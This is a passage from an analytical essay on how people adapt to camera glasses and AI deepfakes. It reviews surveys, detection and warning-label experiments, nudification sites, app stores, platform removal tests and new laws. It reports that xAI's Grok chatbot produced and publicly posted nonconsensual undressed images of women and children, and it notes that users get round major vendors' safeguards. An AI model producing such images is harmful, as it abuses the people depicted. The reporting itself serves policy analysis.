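Ambrose's argument about phones is a strong reply to the claim that glasses created secret filming, but it is weaker on scale and detection, which bystanders say are the problem. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 525 people in China, 232 of them current or potential wearers and 293 answering as bystanders. It described six situations that varied the place and whether the wearer and the bystander knew each other. Bystanders wanted more say beforehand, and more control over the sharing of recordings, than wearers were willing to give. In sensitive places, 65–90% of bystanders said they would take some defensive action. People often do less than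 they say, but the gap between the two groups suggests that asking wearers to be considerate will not satisfy bystanders.

Wang and colleagues had 20 people assess twelve protective technologies in paired interviews. Every design involved a trade-off. For instance, noticeable signals disrupted conversation, and tools for refusing consent put the burden on bystanders.

Other surveys had similar results. In France, 67% of 2,128 adults surveyed for CNIL in January 2026 said the glasses endanger privacy. *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), from a commercial review site, reports an American poll in which 85% of adults favoured a legal requirement for a visible recording indicator. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as the general population to say that the glasses had changed how they behave in public. One kind of adaptation has fallen to the people at risk. Some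 bystanders now carry apps that scan for the glasses' Bluetooth signal, as Tom's Guide's *People are using custom apps and $30 gadgets* describes.

### What changed between the two dates

The norm about filming strangers has changed least. The New Yorker wrote in 2014 that an indicator light did not seem enough to make Glass look honest, and CNIL says much the same about the lights on current models. Millions of buyers evidently feel free to wear a camera, so owners and everyone else may now disagree. No one has surveyed comparable samples with the same question in both 2013 and 2026.

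The companies' conduct changed more. Google gave way on face recognition within weeks and later withdrew the product, while Meta has kept selling through lawsuits and bans. Meta has a fashionable partner with its own shops and customers, and it owns the platform where wearers post their videos, though it may not be more powerful than Google was.

The biggest change since 2013 is probably the device itself. Google Glass cost $1,500 and was easy to recognize, so strangers could mock the wearer and a café could throw him out. Meta's glasses are cheaper and look like ordinary Ray-Bans, so the same disapproval has less effect because people can't easily tell who is wearing them. One partnership makes about four-fifths of camera glasses, which gives regulators a point of control that the Saudi government lacked, but Apple, Samsung and Google are all rumoured to be preparing their own.

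## What surveys and experiments show about people's capacity to adapt

Camera glasses can record only what happens in front of the wearer, but an image generator can use an ordinary portrait to show somebody naked, drunk at work or confessing to a crime. People therefore can't protect themselves by watching out for cameras. They could still adapt by condemning the makers of such pictures until few people want to make them, by learning to recognise fakes, or by refusing to think worse of the person a fake depicts. Surveys give some evidence about condemnation, and psychologists have tested the other two responses in experiments.

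### Disapproval, and the teenagers who make fakes anyway

In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The true share is probably higher, because some victims never find out. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), which presents the survey, reports that threats to share pictures were the most common kind of abuse involving intimate images, and altered or fabricated pictures the least common.

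*Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by the child-protection charity Thorn, reports that 6% of American teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes and 10% said they personally knew a victim. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises families on media, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,314 people aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Eight percent said they had made sexual content with AI (11% of boys and 4% of girls). That total includes pictures of fictional characters, celebrities and the teenagers themselves, so the share who have made a fake nude of a classmate is probably smaller.

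Far more teenagers disapprove of making AI-generated sexual content without the subject's permission than make it. Among the 586 who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 82% agreed that making it without the subject's permission should be illegal, and only 6% disagreed. Girls were more likely than boys to agree strongly (72% versus 57%).

One reason this disapproval has not ended the practice is that a few offenders can harm many people. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudification app on photographs from social media and made fake nudes of more than 30 girls. A made-up example shows how the numbers can grow:

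2% of pupils making fakes × 5 targets each = up to 10% of pupils targeted

A norm that 98% of pupils obey would then still leave one in ten as victims.

Opinions about what the law should say may also have little influence in the places where people share the pictures. Teenagers who had shared such content, or knew someone who had, most often said it was shared through disappearing posts (55%), private group chats (48%) and direct messages (45%). The sender usually chooses who sees these, and a boy whose friends want to see the picture can expect their approval. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) lists peer pressure among the motives of American teenagers who make fake nudes of their peers, along with arousal, curiosity, revenge and bullying. Others may not think they are doing harm. In Common Sense Media's survey, 23% of those who had seen AI-generated sexual content thought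 it less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt", though some of them may have had cartoon characters in mind.

Two school cases count against the simple idea that repeat contact restrains people. Shame should work best in a school, where the person who made the picture has to face the person in it. But at Westfield the girls were the ones who felt humiliated in class, and the school temporarily suspended only one of the boys. A Louisiana middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making such images of her and her friends.

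Meanwhile, the likely targets are adapting. Two-thirds of the teenagers were at least somewhat worried that someone would depict them in a deepfake without their consent. Of those, 38% had become more careful about what they posted, 30% had made their accounts private, and 9% had deleted accounts (about 6% of all the teenagers surveyed).

One survey suggests that AI nudification is several times more common than that. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, reported on 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in January 2025. Of these, 55% had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves, and 36% said that someone had made a naked AI image of them without their consent. If these figures are right, most teenagers use the tools, so it would be inaccurate to say that they generally condemn the practice.

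There are good reasons to doubt Steel's survey result. Its participants came from a commercial panel of volunteers, and only 967 of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form let their children take part. Of the 936 young people who agreed to continue, 264 gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17, which suggests that the panel did not reliably identify who was answering. Four of the five answers to each question meant that the person had done the thing at least once, so anyone who clicked at random would usually have counted as a user. Steel removed people who answered too fast or failed an attention check, but such checks miss some careless answers.

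The figures from Thorn and Common Sense Media are closer to each other. In Common Sense Media's survey, 11% of the teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content had seen some that depicted them. That is about 5% of all the teenagers surveyed, close to Thorn's 6%, although a few may have made the pictures themselves.

### Telling fakes from real video

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested how well people recognise videos made by seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions. In each session a volunteer watched 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake, and marked each as real or fake. Some clips came from the new generators and some from two earlier collections, which consisted largely of face swaps and manipulated faces.

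The volunteers caught 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the earlier collections. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance, but a coin toss is the wrong comparison for that number. The volunteers also called 24% of the real clips fake, so people who could see no difference at all would have caught only about 24% of the fakes. Their accuracy over equal numbers of real and fake clips was:

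(52.6% + 76.0%) / 2 = 64.3%

Across all seven generators, the volunteers did better than guessing, which gives 50%, but worse than the 75% they managed on the face swaps in one of the earlier collections. The paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, is therefore an exaggeration overall, but it is accurate for at least one generator, LTX 2.3. When that model animated the first frame of a real video, the volunteers identified 25.2% of the results as fake, and they mislabeled real clips as fake at almost exactly the same rate. They caught about three-quarters of the clips from two commercial generators, xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 and Alibaba's Wan 2.6.

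An accuracy of 64% is little use on a social media feed where most clips are real. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 clips are fake. A viewer as good as these volunteers would suspect 53 of the fakes and 216 of the 900 real clips, so four out of five suspicions would be wrong. A viewer who expected fewer fakes would wrongly suspect fewer real clips but miss more fakes. The test was easier than real life because the volunteers were looking for fakes and could replay each clip ten times, but harder because they had no sound and did not know who had posted the clip. The test did not measure how well people recognise cloned voices or still pictures.

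Whether training would help is less clear, because psychologists have mostly tested brief warnings and media-literacy messages, not months of practice. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) review that work in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* and conclude that general warnings offer little or no help in detecting deepfakes and often lower trust in everything.

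Tests of detection software suggest why lessons in spotting fakes might not last. Shykula and colleagues scored programs on how often they rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip, with 50% being chance. The best program, trained on older face manipulations, scored 69.7%. Retraining it on clips from one new generator raised its score to at least 93% on three commercial generators, but it scored only about 70% on a fourth, Kling 3.0. Retraining it on clips from another generator, LTX 2.3, made it slightly worse on average. People who learn the flaws of one generator may be equally unprepared for the next. Teaching them to check who published a clip and whether anyone has the original file, as photojournalism contests do, may be more useful.

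In Common Sense Media's survey of American teenagers, 44% said their schools or teachers had taught them nothing about identifying fake or AI-generated content, and 28% said the same of their parents or family.

### Believing a label and judging the person anyway

Viewers who cannot recognize a fake video could still learn from a label that it is fake. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach by requiring people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The approach assumes that viewers who believe a label will disregard the video.

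Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested that assumption in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute deepfake, made by swapping one actor's face for another's, in which a fictional local official named John Carter admitted in a bar that he had taken a bribe. A comparison group watched a genuine video in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say.

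In the first experiment, participants warned that the video was a deepfake gave an average rating of 0.87, while the comparison group averaged −0.40. The difference was 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect. Of the 75 people warned, 52 said they thought the video was fake. Those 52 also averaged 0.87, and more than half of them still cited what Carter said in the video as a reason for thinking him guilty.

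The second experiment added the genuine version of the confession and a general warning to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The average guilt ratings were:

| Warning before the video | Deepfake confession | Genuine confession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific warning that this video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

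The comparison group, which could not hear the confession, averaged −0.29, so the specific warning removed more than half, but not all, of the deepfake's effect. The general warning did not make participants more likely to call either video a deepfake, but it lowered their ratings of guilt for both, so it also helped a man who had really confessed. The specific warning helped him too, although it was false when it came before the genuine video. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In the third experiment, British participants watched a vegan influencer admit to eating meat. A false warning reduced their belief in the genuine confession only slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance.

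Clark and Lewandowsky concede that the fictional setting may explain part of the result. Participants knew Carter only from the video, and might have assumed that the story would include a confession only if he was guilty. The remaining effect was also mild, since a rating of 1 meant only "maybe yes".

Spearing and colleagues had 1,250 people in Britain read a 399-word account of a fictional hit-and-run, in which a local politician commented on the state of the roads. Most participants then saw a deepfake of a witness naming him as the driver. A warning that the video was probably false lowered ratings of his guilt and accounted for about 13% of the variation in them, but the ratings stayed higher than among people who saw no video. The politician did not appear in the deepfake, so a fabricated recording of one person can harm another.

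Explanations from journalists might do more than a one-line label, but the results conflict. In an experiment with 2,085 people, a fact-check greatly reduced and in some cases eliminated the damage that fake scandal videos did to an innocent politician. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with American and Dutch viewers in which fact-checks made people less likely to think the footage was real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler likewise found that a deepfake harmed 802 participants' views of a politician even though they did not find it very credible.

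### The liar's dividend

The general warning helped Carter even when his confession was genuine. Politicians may be able to get the same help by dismissing a genuine recording or report as fabricated, a benefit that the legal scholars Chesney and Citron named the *liar's dividend*.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022, on whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals misinformation. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four retired or inactive politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some read a transcript and others, in two of the experiments, watched the video. Some participants then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political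 opponents.

When a scandal was reported in text, politicians who claimed the story was fake gained about 0.2 standard deviations of support compared with those who said nothing. In one experiment, the claim cut the share of people who would not support the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Supporters of the rival party also became less opposed. When the scandal was shown on video, three of the four comparisons showed no clear gain. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

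Schiff and colleagues also compared crying fake with other replies to a scandal reported in text. It gained more support than an apology, but its advantage over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from lying, which politicians could do long before deepfakes existed. Crying fake did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, though in some of the experiments fewer than a quarter of participants trusted the media to begin with.

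A newer experiment found that politicians benefited substantially from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed genuine footage of two American state politicians slurring their words to 182 people in Germany, most of them students, in early 2024. Participants who read that the politician had called the video a deepfake rated the first politician's leadership 4.39 out of 7 and the second's 4.07. Those who read an apology gave ratings of 2.97 and 3.01. The politician's reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in the ratings.

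The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Grohmann and colleagues compared the lie only with an apology, which in this case meant admitting to being drunk at work, whereas Schiff and colleagues compared crying fake over a video with silence. The apology itself may have lowered the politicians' ratings. Only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings came from people who believed the lie and so thought the genuine video was fake. Still, people who read one politician's apology rated the video, on average, almost exactly at "undecided" on whether someone had manipulated it, so there was doubt even when the politician had admitted that the video was real.

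### Why a known fake can still hurt

The damage in these experiments came mostly from people misjudging what someone had done. A fake nude can do harm without persuading anyone. The boys at Westfield knew their pictures were fake because they had made them, but the girls still had to sit in class with people who had seen the pictures. Steel reviews earlier research in which victims of sexual deepfakes felt powerless and dehumanised, avoided social media, and worried when they were out in public about who might have seen the pictures. An "AI-generated" label doesn't remove any of those fears, because the victim is upset that someone made the picture and that others looked at it.

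Whether viewers believe a fake matters more where people punish women for what a picture seems to show. In *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), the women's main fear was that a fake would spread quickly and that others would treat it as credible evidence. If viewers there learned to doubt such pictures, these women would have less to fear for their reputations. Classmates may likewise come to dismiss every nude as a probable fake, which would help protect a girl's reputation but do much less for her if she feels degraded by the picture itself.

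General doubt about pictures would also help some victims of genuine leaks, who could protect their reputations by saying the picture was fake. But a man whose victim had filmed him hitting her could use the same excuse. None of the experiments on labels or the liar's dividend used sexual images, and showing participants a fabricated nude of a real person would cause the harm being studied. Researchers can therefore only guess how much viewers discount such pictures, based on their reactions to material about bribes, gaffes and traffic accidents.

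### What an eight-minute study leaves out

The experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky and by Spearing and colleagues took participants six to eight minutes, and usually each person judged a stranger, alone, after watching one video. Real viewers see many fakes over years, talk about them with friends, and learn which sources have misled them. The short format could make people look worse at adapting than they are, since a warning that seems odd in an experiment may become routine. It could also make them look better. PsyPost reports that the politicians' reputations had largely recovered within a week, but the participants were not seeing new fakes of the same politicians every day.

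Change over time is the hardest thing to measure. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the share of Schiff and colleagues' participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. Over the same period, the excuse that opponents had faked a video went from making no clear difference to winning some support. Awareness of deepfakes may have made the excuse more believable, but the second experiment also followed an election, when partisan feeling was high, and used a different recruitment company.

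Repeated surveys could separate a lasting trend from a coincidence. When Common Sense Media asked American teenagers whether they had seen online pornography, 73% said yes in 2023 and 74% in 2025. If it keeps asking its newer questions about AI, it could show whether fewer boys make fakes as disapproval grows or whether more of them come to think that nobody gets hurt. Researchers would still find it hard to separate the effect of familiarity from that of new laws or better tools, because they can't randomly assign people to grow up with image generators.

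## Bans on AI tools that undress people in photographs

Most teenagers who have seen AI-made sexual pictures think making them without the subject's permission should be illegal, and legislators increasingly agree. Since 2024 they have passed laws against publishing fabricated nudes, making them and, in South Korea, viewing them. On 2 December 2026 the European Union banned the software that produces them. Sites that specialise in undressing people in photographs still attract millions of visitors a month, but most of these laws are less than two years old.

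### From skilled editing to a free service

The composite nudes of 1888 required a darkroom, and later ones required practice with Photoshop. People without the skill could post a photograph of a woman on 4chan's request board and ask a stranger to edit it so that she appeared nude. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that strangers there now use AI to do this. They read the text of 1,000 opening posts and judged that 86.1% asked for a fabricated sexual image. Posters often described the women as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates, and most of the women seemed to be private individuals.

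With a nudification tool, a person can make a fake nude without a stranger's help. The software estimates the outline of a clothed body and replaces it with a naked one. Euronews (2026) reports that this takes only seconds and a single photograph from social media. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that a typical site gives new users between one and five free pictures, and that the cheapest sites then charge a dollar or less for each one. Many of the sites rely on general image generators whose developers let anyone download and modify them. One early undressing program worked only on women because its makers had trained it only on women's bodies.

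### What the counts include

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, searched the open web in March 2026 and found 181 sites where users could upload a photograph of a real person and get a sexual image back. Together the sites averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month from December 2025 to March 2026, and the busiest had more than 9 million.

That total is probably higher than the number of people who undressed somebody. A visitor who tried three sites may count three times. The list also includes face-swapping tools, video generators and clothes-changing software for the fashion trade, whose users may have wanted something harmless. The total is too low in other ways, because it omits undressing bots on messaging services and software that people run on their own computers. The list also leaves out AI companions and most generators of invented people. Of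 the 181 sites, 163 were accessible from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026. Two of these checked that users were adults, 61 asked them to click "yes", and 100 did neither.

The figures for phone apps need more caution. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls. It searched Apple's and Google's app stores and tested the apps it found on AI-generated photographs of fictional women. The accounts could get 135 apps that would undress a woman or put her into a sexual video. The parental controls made little difference because Apple and Google base age ratings on developers' own descriptions of their apps.

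The 135 apps together had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. In January the same group had found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. A 33-fold rise in revenue in nine months is too large to come from growth in undressing alone. The October search also covered general terms for photo and video editing, so the list probably includes popular apps that most people use for something else. The number of apps is good evidence that the stores' checks failed, but the downloads and revenue are a poor measure of how many people make fake nudes.

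### Whom the laws target

The American Take It Down Act targets publication and does not punish someone who makes a fake nude and shows it to nobody. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms to remove intimate images, genuine or fabricated, within 48 hours of a valid report. Platforms that fail to comply risk a penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the University of Michigan article *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026).

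Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a fabricated intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence of asking covers people who use request boards to have others make the pictures. Parliament had already made it a crime to share such images, and its ban on supplying the tools followed in June.

South Korea also punishes people who possess, buy, store or watch sexual deepfakes. Its National Assembly voted in September 2024 for sentences of up to three years in prison, after a scandal over fabricated sexual images of schoolgirls and other women on the messaging service Telegram. In principle, punishing viewers reduces demand, which a law against makers does not. Enforcing the law also requires the police to find out what people keep and watch on their own phones.

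An amendment to the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), regulates the tools themselves. It bars companies from supplying AI systems in the EU that are meant to produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bars them from supplying general systems for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the systems have adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct misuse. Acceptable safeguards include filtering users' requests, checking finished pictures and training a model to refuse.

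A general image generator stays legal if its protections match the best current practice, but an undressing service stays legal only if it can reliably obtain and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. The rule does not cover invented people, cartoons or virtual fitting rooms that expose nothing intimate. It lets doctors make such images with the patient's consent, or without it if the patient cannot give it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

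The EU amendment bans dedicated undressing tools and requires safeguards in all other systems, much like Britain's section 99. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, that "this is not a strict prohibition," meaning that legality depends on what a system is for and how people use it. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German campaign group, had asked for roughly this arrangement in April. It supported a ban but feared that a careless one would make developers of open-source models, which anyone may download and change, liable for what other people did with them. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026), published on the German news site netzpolitik.org, explains that under the final rules, anyone who strips the safeguards from such a model is responsible for the altered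 version.

The amendment defines intimate parts by anatomy, so it does not cover a fake picture of a Muslim woman without her hijab, which she may experience as a serious violation. The researcher Silvia Semenzin, who gave Soares that example, also thinks that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims do not have to prove they refused.

Ordinary users may also escape the ban. The amendment forbids a "deployer" to use an AI system to make such pictures, but the AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people acting privately. The case of a schoolboy who undresses a classmate in a photograph probably remains a matter for national criminal law, which differs between countries. In Germany, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, fabricating a sexual image of someone was not yet a crime in itself, though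 the justice ministry was drafting a bill.

### Grok, where one company controlled everything

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users tagged Grok in replies to women's photographs on X and asked it to undress the women, and it posted the images in public replies. According to Euronews, it made millions of explicit images of women and children without their consent. Some requests were meant to humiliate women in other ways, such as by showing a woman fatter, or as a corpse in a morgue.

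One company ran the image generator, the place where users asked for pictures and the place where the pictures appeared, which together covered nearly everything a regulator might want to control. After an international outcry, the company limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against using it to undress people on 14 January.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most date from the end of December to 11 January, with about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. By then Grok appeared to have stopped making the requested pictures in public replies.

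These figures count requests, not finished pictures, so they measure demand and are only indirect evidence of output. Requests also peaked when press coverage did, and some of the fall may be because people lost interest in a joke that had been in the news. Still, the company could evidently close the public route within days once it decided to. It closed other routes less thoroughly. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, said that the January measures did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant. In late March the researchers could still find sexualised pictures from December on X, and Soares wrote in June that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

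The European Commission opened an investigation of X in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law applied because Grok was part of a platform it covers. Stand-alone undressing sites may fall outside the law, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification but Key Challenges Remain*, and this gap was one argument for amending the AI Act.

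When a single company like X controls access to a tool, enforcement is easy, but one careless decision can do great harm. Users did not have to find a disreputable site, pay it or learn anything, and each victim's followers could see the result beneath her own photograph. Users had made millions of pictures before the company acted.

### After Congress voted

The best evidence on displacement remains the synthetic control study by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, which found more activity than expected on three forums after the House vote and the closure of MrDeepfakes. Besides posts, they counted "newly active" contributors, meaning people who had posted nothing for two months. The deepfake section of Website A gained about 111 more of these a week than its comparison, over 23 weeks:

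111.2 × 23 ≈ 2,560 contributors

An earlier study had counted 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes over the site's whole existence. Even if all of them had moved to Website A, they would not account for the increase. This comparison is rough, because someone who posts, stops for two months and posts again is counted twice, and people who had only looked at MrDeepfakes may have started posting elsewhere. But the increase looks more like displacement combined with growth in the number of people making fakes than displacement alone, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also suggest. In the year they studied, each of the three sites had more activity than MrDeepfakes had in seven years.

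The results for Website B are weaker. Posts tagged "AI-generated" rose, but that tag covers any picture made with AI, which can include pictures of invented people, who cannot be victims. Posts tagged "Fakes" rose by only 17 a week and those tagged "Celebrities" fell by 65 a week, and neither of these two changes was distinguishable from chance.

The American law could not easily have reached all of these forums. Website A uses infrastructure registered in Belize and has no formal removal process. Website B, which has a Dutch registrar, generally removes material on request. Posts on 4chan disappear within days, often before a victim's request could be processed. The study ended on 30 September 2025, nearly eight months before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour rule, so it does not measure the rule's effects.

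Other closures have had similar results. MrDeepfakes opened a week after the discussion site Reddit banned its deepfake forum. In 2018 two large American sites for sex advertising closed after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Researchers cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that advertisements and visitors increased within months on foreign sites beyond the reach of American law, while violence against women did not appear to change. Other research found that some bans reduced abuse on the platform that imposed them. A ban can therefore reduce abuse on one site without reducing the total, which still helps a victim if friends, family and employers would see the picture on that site.

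### Reporting a fake nude to X

Removal duties are meant to protect victims after a picture has spread. Hindi describes how a team led by Qiwei Li at the University of Michigan tested X's response to reports before the American duty began. The team generated 50 realistic nude images of people who do not exist and posted them on X. Posing as the people depicted, they reported 25 under X's rule against nonconsensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringements.

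Within 25 hours, X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright infringement. It removed none of the others in the three weeks the team watched. Both groups contained the same kind of image, and the obvious difference was that a platform can lose legal protection if it ignores copyright claims. Li concluded that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies. But copyright is an odd protection against this harm, because it belongs to whoever made the picture and not to the person in it.

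The experiment covered only one platform and 50 images, but X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement and none of the other 25, a gap too wide to be chance. This supports the idea behind the Take It Down Act, that a legal duty will make platforms act. It also supports the worry that the Act will lead platforms to remove lawful images. American law gives little or no copyright protection to pictures that software generated without much human authorship, so a careful reviewer might have questioned some of the copyright claims, yet X removed every picture they covered. A platform that is penalized for each image it misses, but not for each lawful image it deletes, has a reason to delete whatever anyone reports. Li expects the Act to cause some removals of this kind.

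Quick removal also leaves most of the work to the victim, who has to search for the pictures, document them, report them and keep checking whether they reappear on other sites. The Act modestly reduces this burden.

### Hosts, payment firms and app stores

If the sites are too many and too well hidden to pursue one by one, the companies they depend on may be a better target. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined the technical records of all 181 sites. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack, served 104 of the sites, and Vercel, a hosting company, served 28, together nearly three-quarters of the total. Namecheap had registered 65 of the addresses. The researchers do not suggest that the companies knew what these customers were doing.

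There are fewer owners than sites. The researchers studied 28 sites more closely and found at least 12 groups that seemed to share an operator. They could identify 14 companies behind sites in the sample, and none was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites was registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of service specified Estonian law.

This suggests that a few companies could disrupt much of the business, but perhaps only briefly. An operator with several sites loses little when one goes down, and modern web software makes it quick to move the rest. The researchers therefore think providers would have to act together and keep at it. Payment firms are a less promising target than they seem. The names or logos of Square, Stripe and PayPal each appeared on 20 to 39 sites, but the researchers did not check whether the sites could take payments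 through them. Some card payments passed through cryptocurrency intermediaries, which makes the merchant harder for a card company to recognise.

The ten busiest sites received 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026. More than half came from people who went directly to the site, a quarter from unpaid search results and under 4% from social media. Search engines could therefore reduce traffic considerably by dropping the sites from their results, but most visitors already know the address. Unlike search engines, all six chatbots that the researchers asked for a list of undressing apps, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, refused to provide one.

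App stores have the most direct control, since Apple and Google approve each app and can remove it. In March 2026 the researchers easily found undressing apps in both stores, but by June the same searches found none. In October the Tech Transparency Project found 135 with a wider set of searches. Apple tightened its rules three days after the project asked it for comment, forbidding apps that make "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and apps with hidden features. Google suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted some searches. Removed apps kept working on phones that already had them. Both companies had always forbidden undressing apps, but they did most about them when someone publicised their failures.

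### The first day of the European ban

On the morning of 2 December, journalists at Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tried from Germany and Italy to open the ten most-visited undressing sites. Nine were still available, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide.

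The journalists also checked the sites' safeguards, and most sites seemed to rely on asking users to confirm that they had consent. To avoid undressing a real person, the journalists uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. No site rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free.

The test shows how easily a user can get a fake nude, but it does not quite prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the person in the picture did not exist. A site could claim that it would have blocked a photograph of a real woman, though nothing suggests that any of the sites could tell the difference. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legal way to test them with photographs that volunteers donate.

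The authorities were not ready for a rapid campaign either. Each member state's market regulator enforces the ban, but in June only eight of the 27 had named one. Berdaï listed Italy and Denmark among the few countries whose national laws let them enforce it. Germany has since given the job to its Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. Nine of the ten sites still opened in two of the better-prepared countries. The European Commission's consultation on draft guidelines for the ban runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

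### How to judge a ban this young

If a site is still online on the first day of a ban, its operators have not closed it voluntarily, but it is too early to judge whether regulators can force them to. More time does not guarantee that enforcement will succeed. American prosecutors have had since 1968 to enforce the ban on bugging equipment, and they still convict spyware makers only occasionally.

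The ban will probably affect some companies more than others. A fine of 7% of worldwide turnover is a serious threat to a company like xAI, Apple or Google, which has offices, a reputation and customers in Europe, but means little to an operator with a post-office address in another hemisphere. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the ban, told Soares that most AI companies already had protections and would have few extra costs. If she is right, the ban mainly adds a legal threat against companies that neglect safeguards, as X did, and does less about sites that exist to undress people. Köver notes that users can get round even OpenAI's and Google's protections.

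Supporters also value the ban because it sets a norm. Euronews (2026) called the agreement a clear signal that these apps are a serious form of digital sexual abuse, and quoted Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, as saying that people had seen "a lacuna in the law". Some users rely on that gap. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found a 4chan user arguing that undressing someone with software could not be illegal because the "naked version" does not exist. A clear prohibition removes that argument and gives teachers, parents and company moderators a rule to point to, which matters in schools where boys treated the pictures as a joke.

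But the norm may have the least influence where people make the most pictures. On the same boards, users call those who fulfil requests "wizards" and "master", and some of those who fulfil them say they do it for the praise. People admired for breaking a rule may not care that legislators disapprove. The law is more likely to influence those with something to lose, such as a student, a hosting company or a developer selling a photo editor through an app store. In April 2025, a large marketplace for AI models changed its policies in anticipation of the Take It Down Act, five days before the House passed it.

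Visits to the sites offer one way to test the ban over the next year. In October about one in six visits to Indicator's sites came from the EU. If visits from the EU fall while visits from elsewhere hold steady, the ban will be the most likely explanation, though some Europeans may disguise where they are. The ten busiest sites on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's list received about 54 million visits a month last winter, and Indicator's ten received 38 million in October, but these totals don't establish a decline because the two groups chose their sites differently. Visit totals also don't measure the number of victims. Only repeated surveys that ask the same questions in countries with and without a ban could show whether fewer people find themselves in such pictures.

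## Consent rules and labels for cloned voices, faces and video

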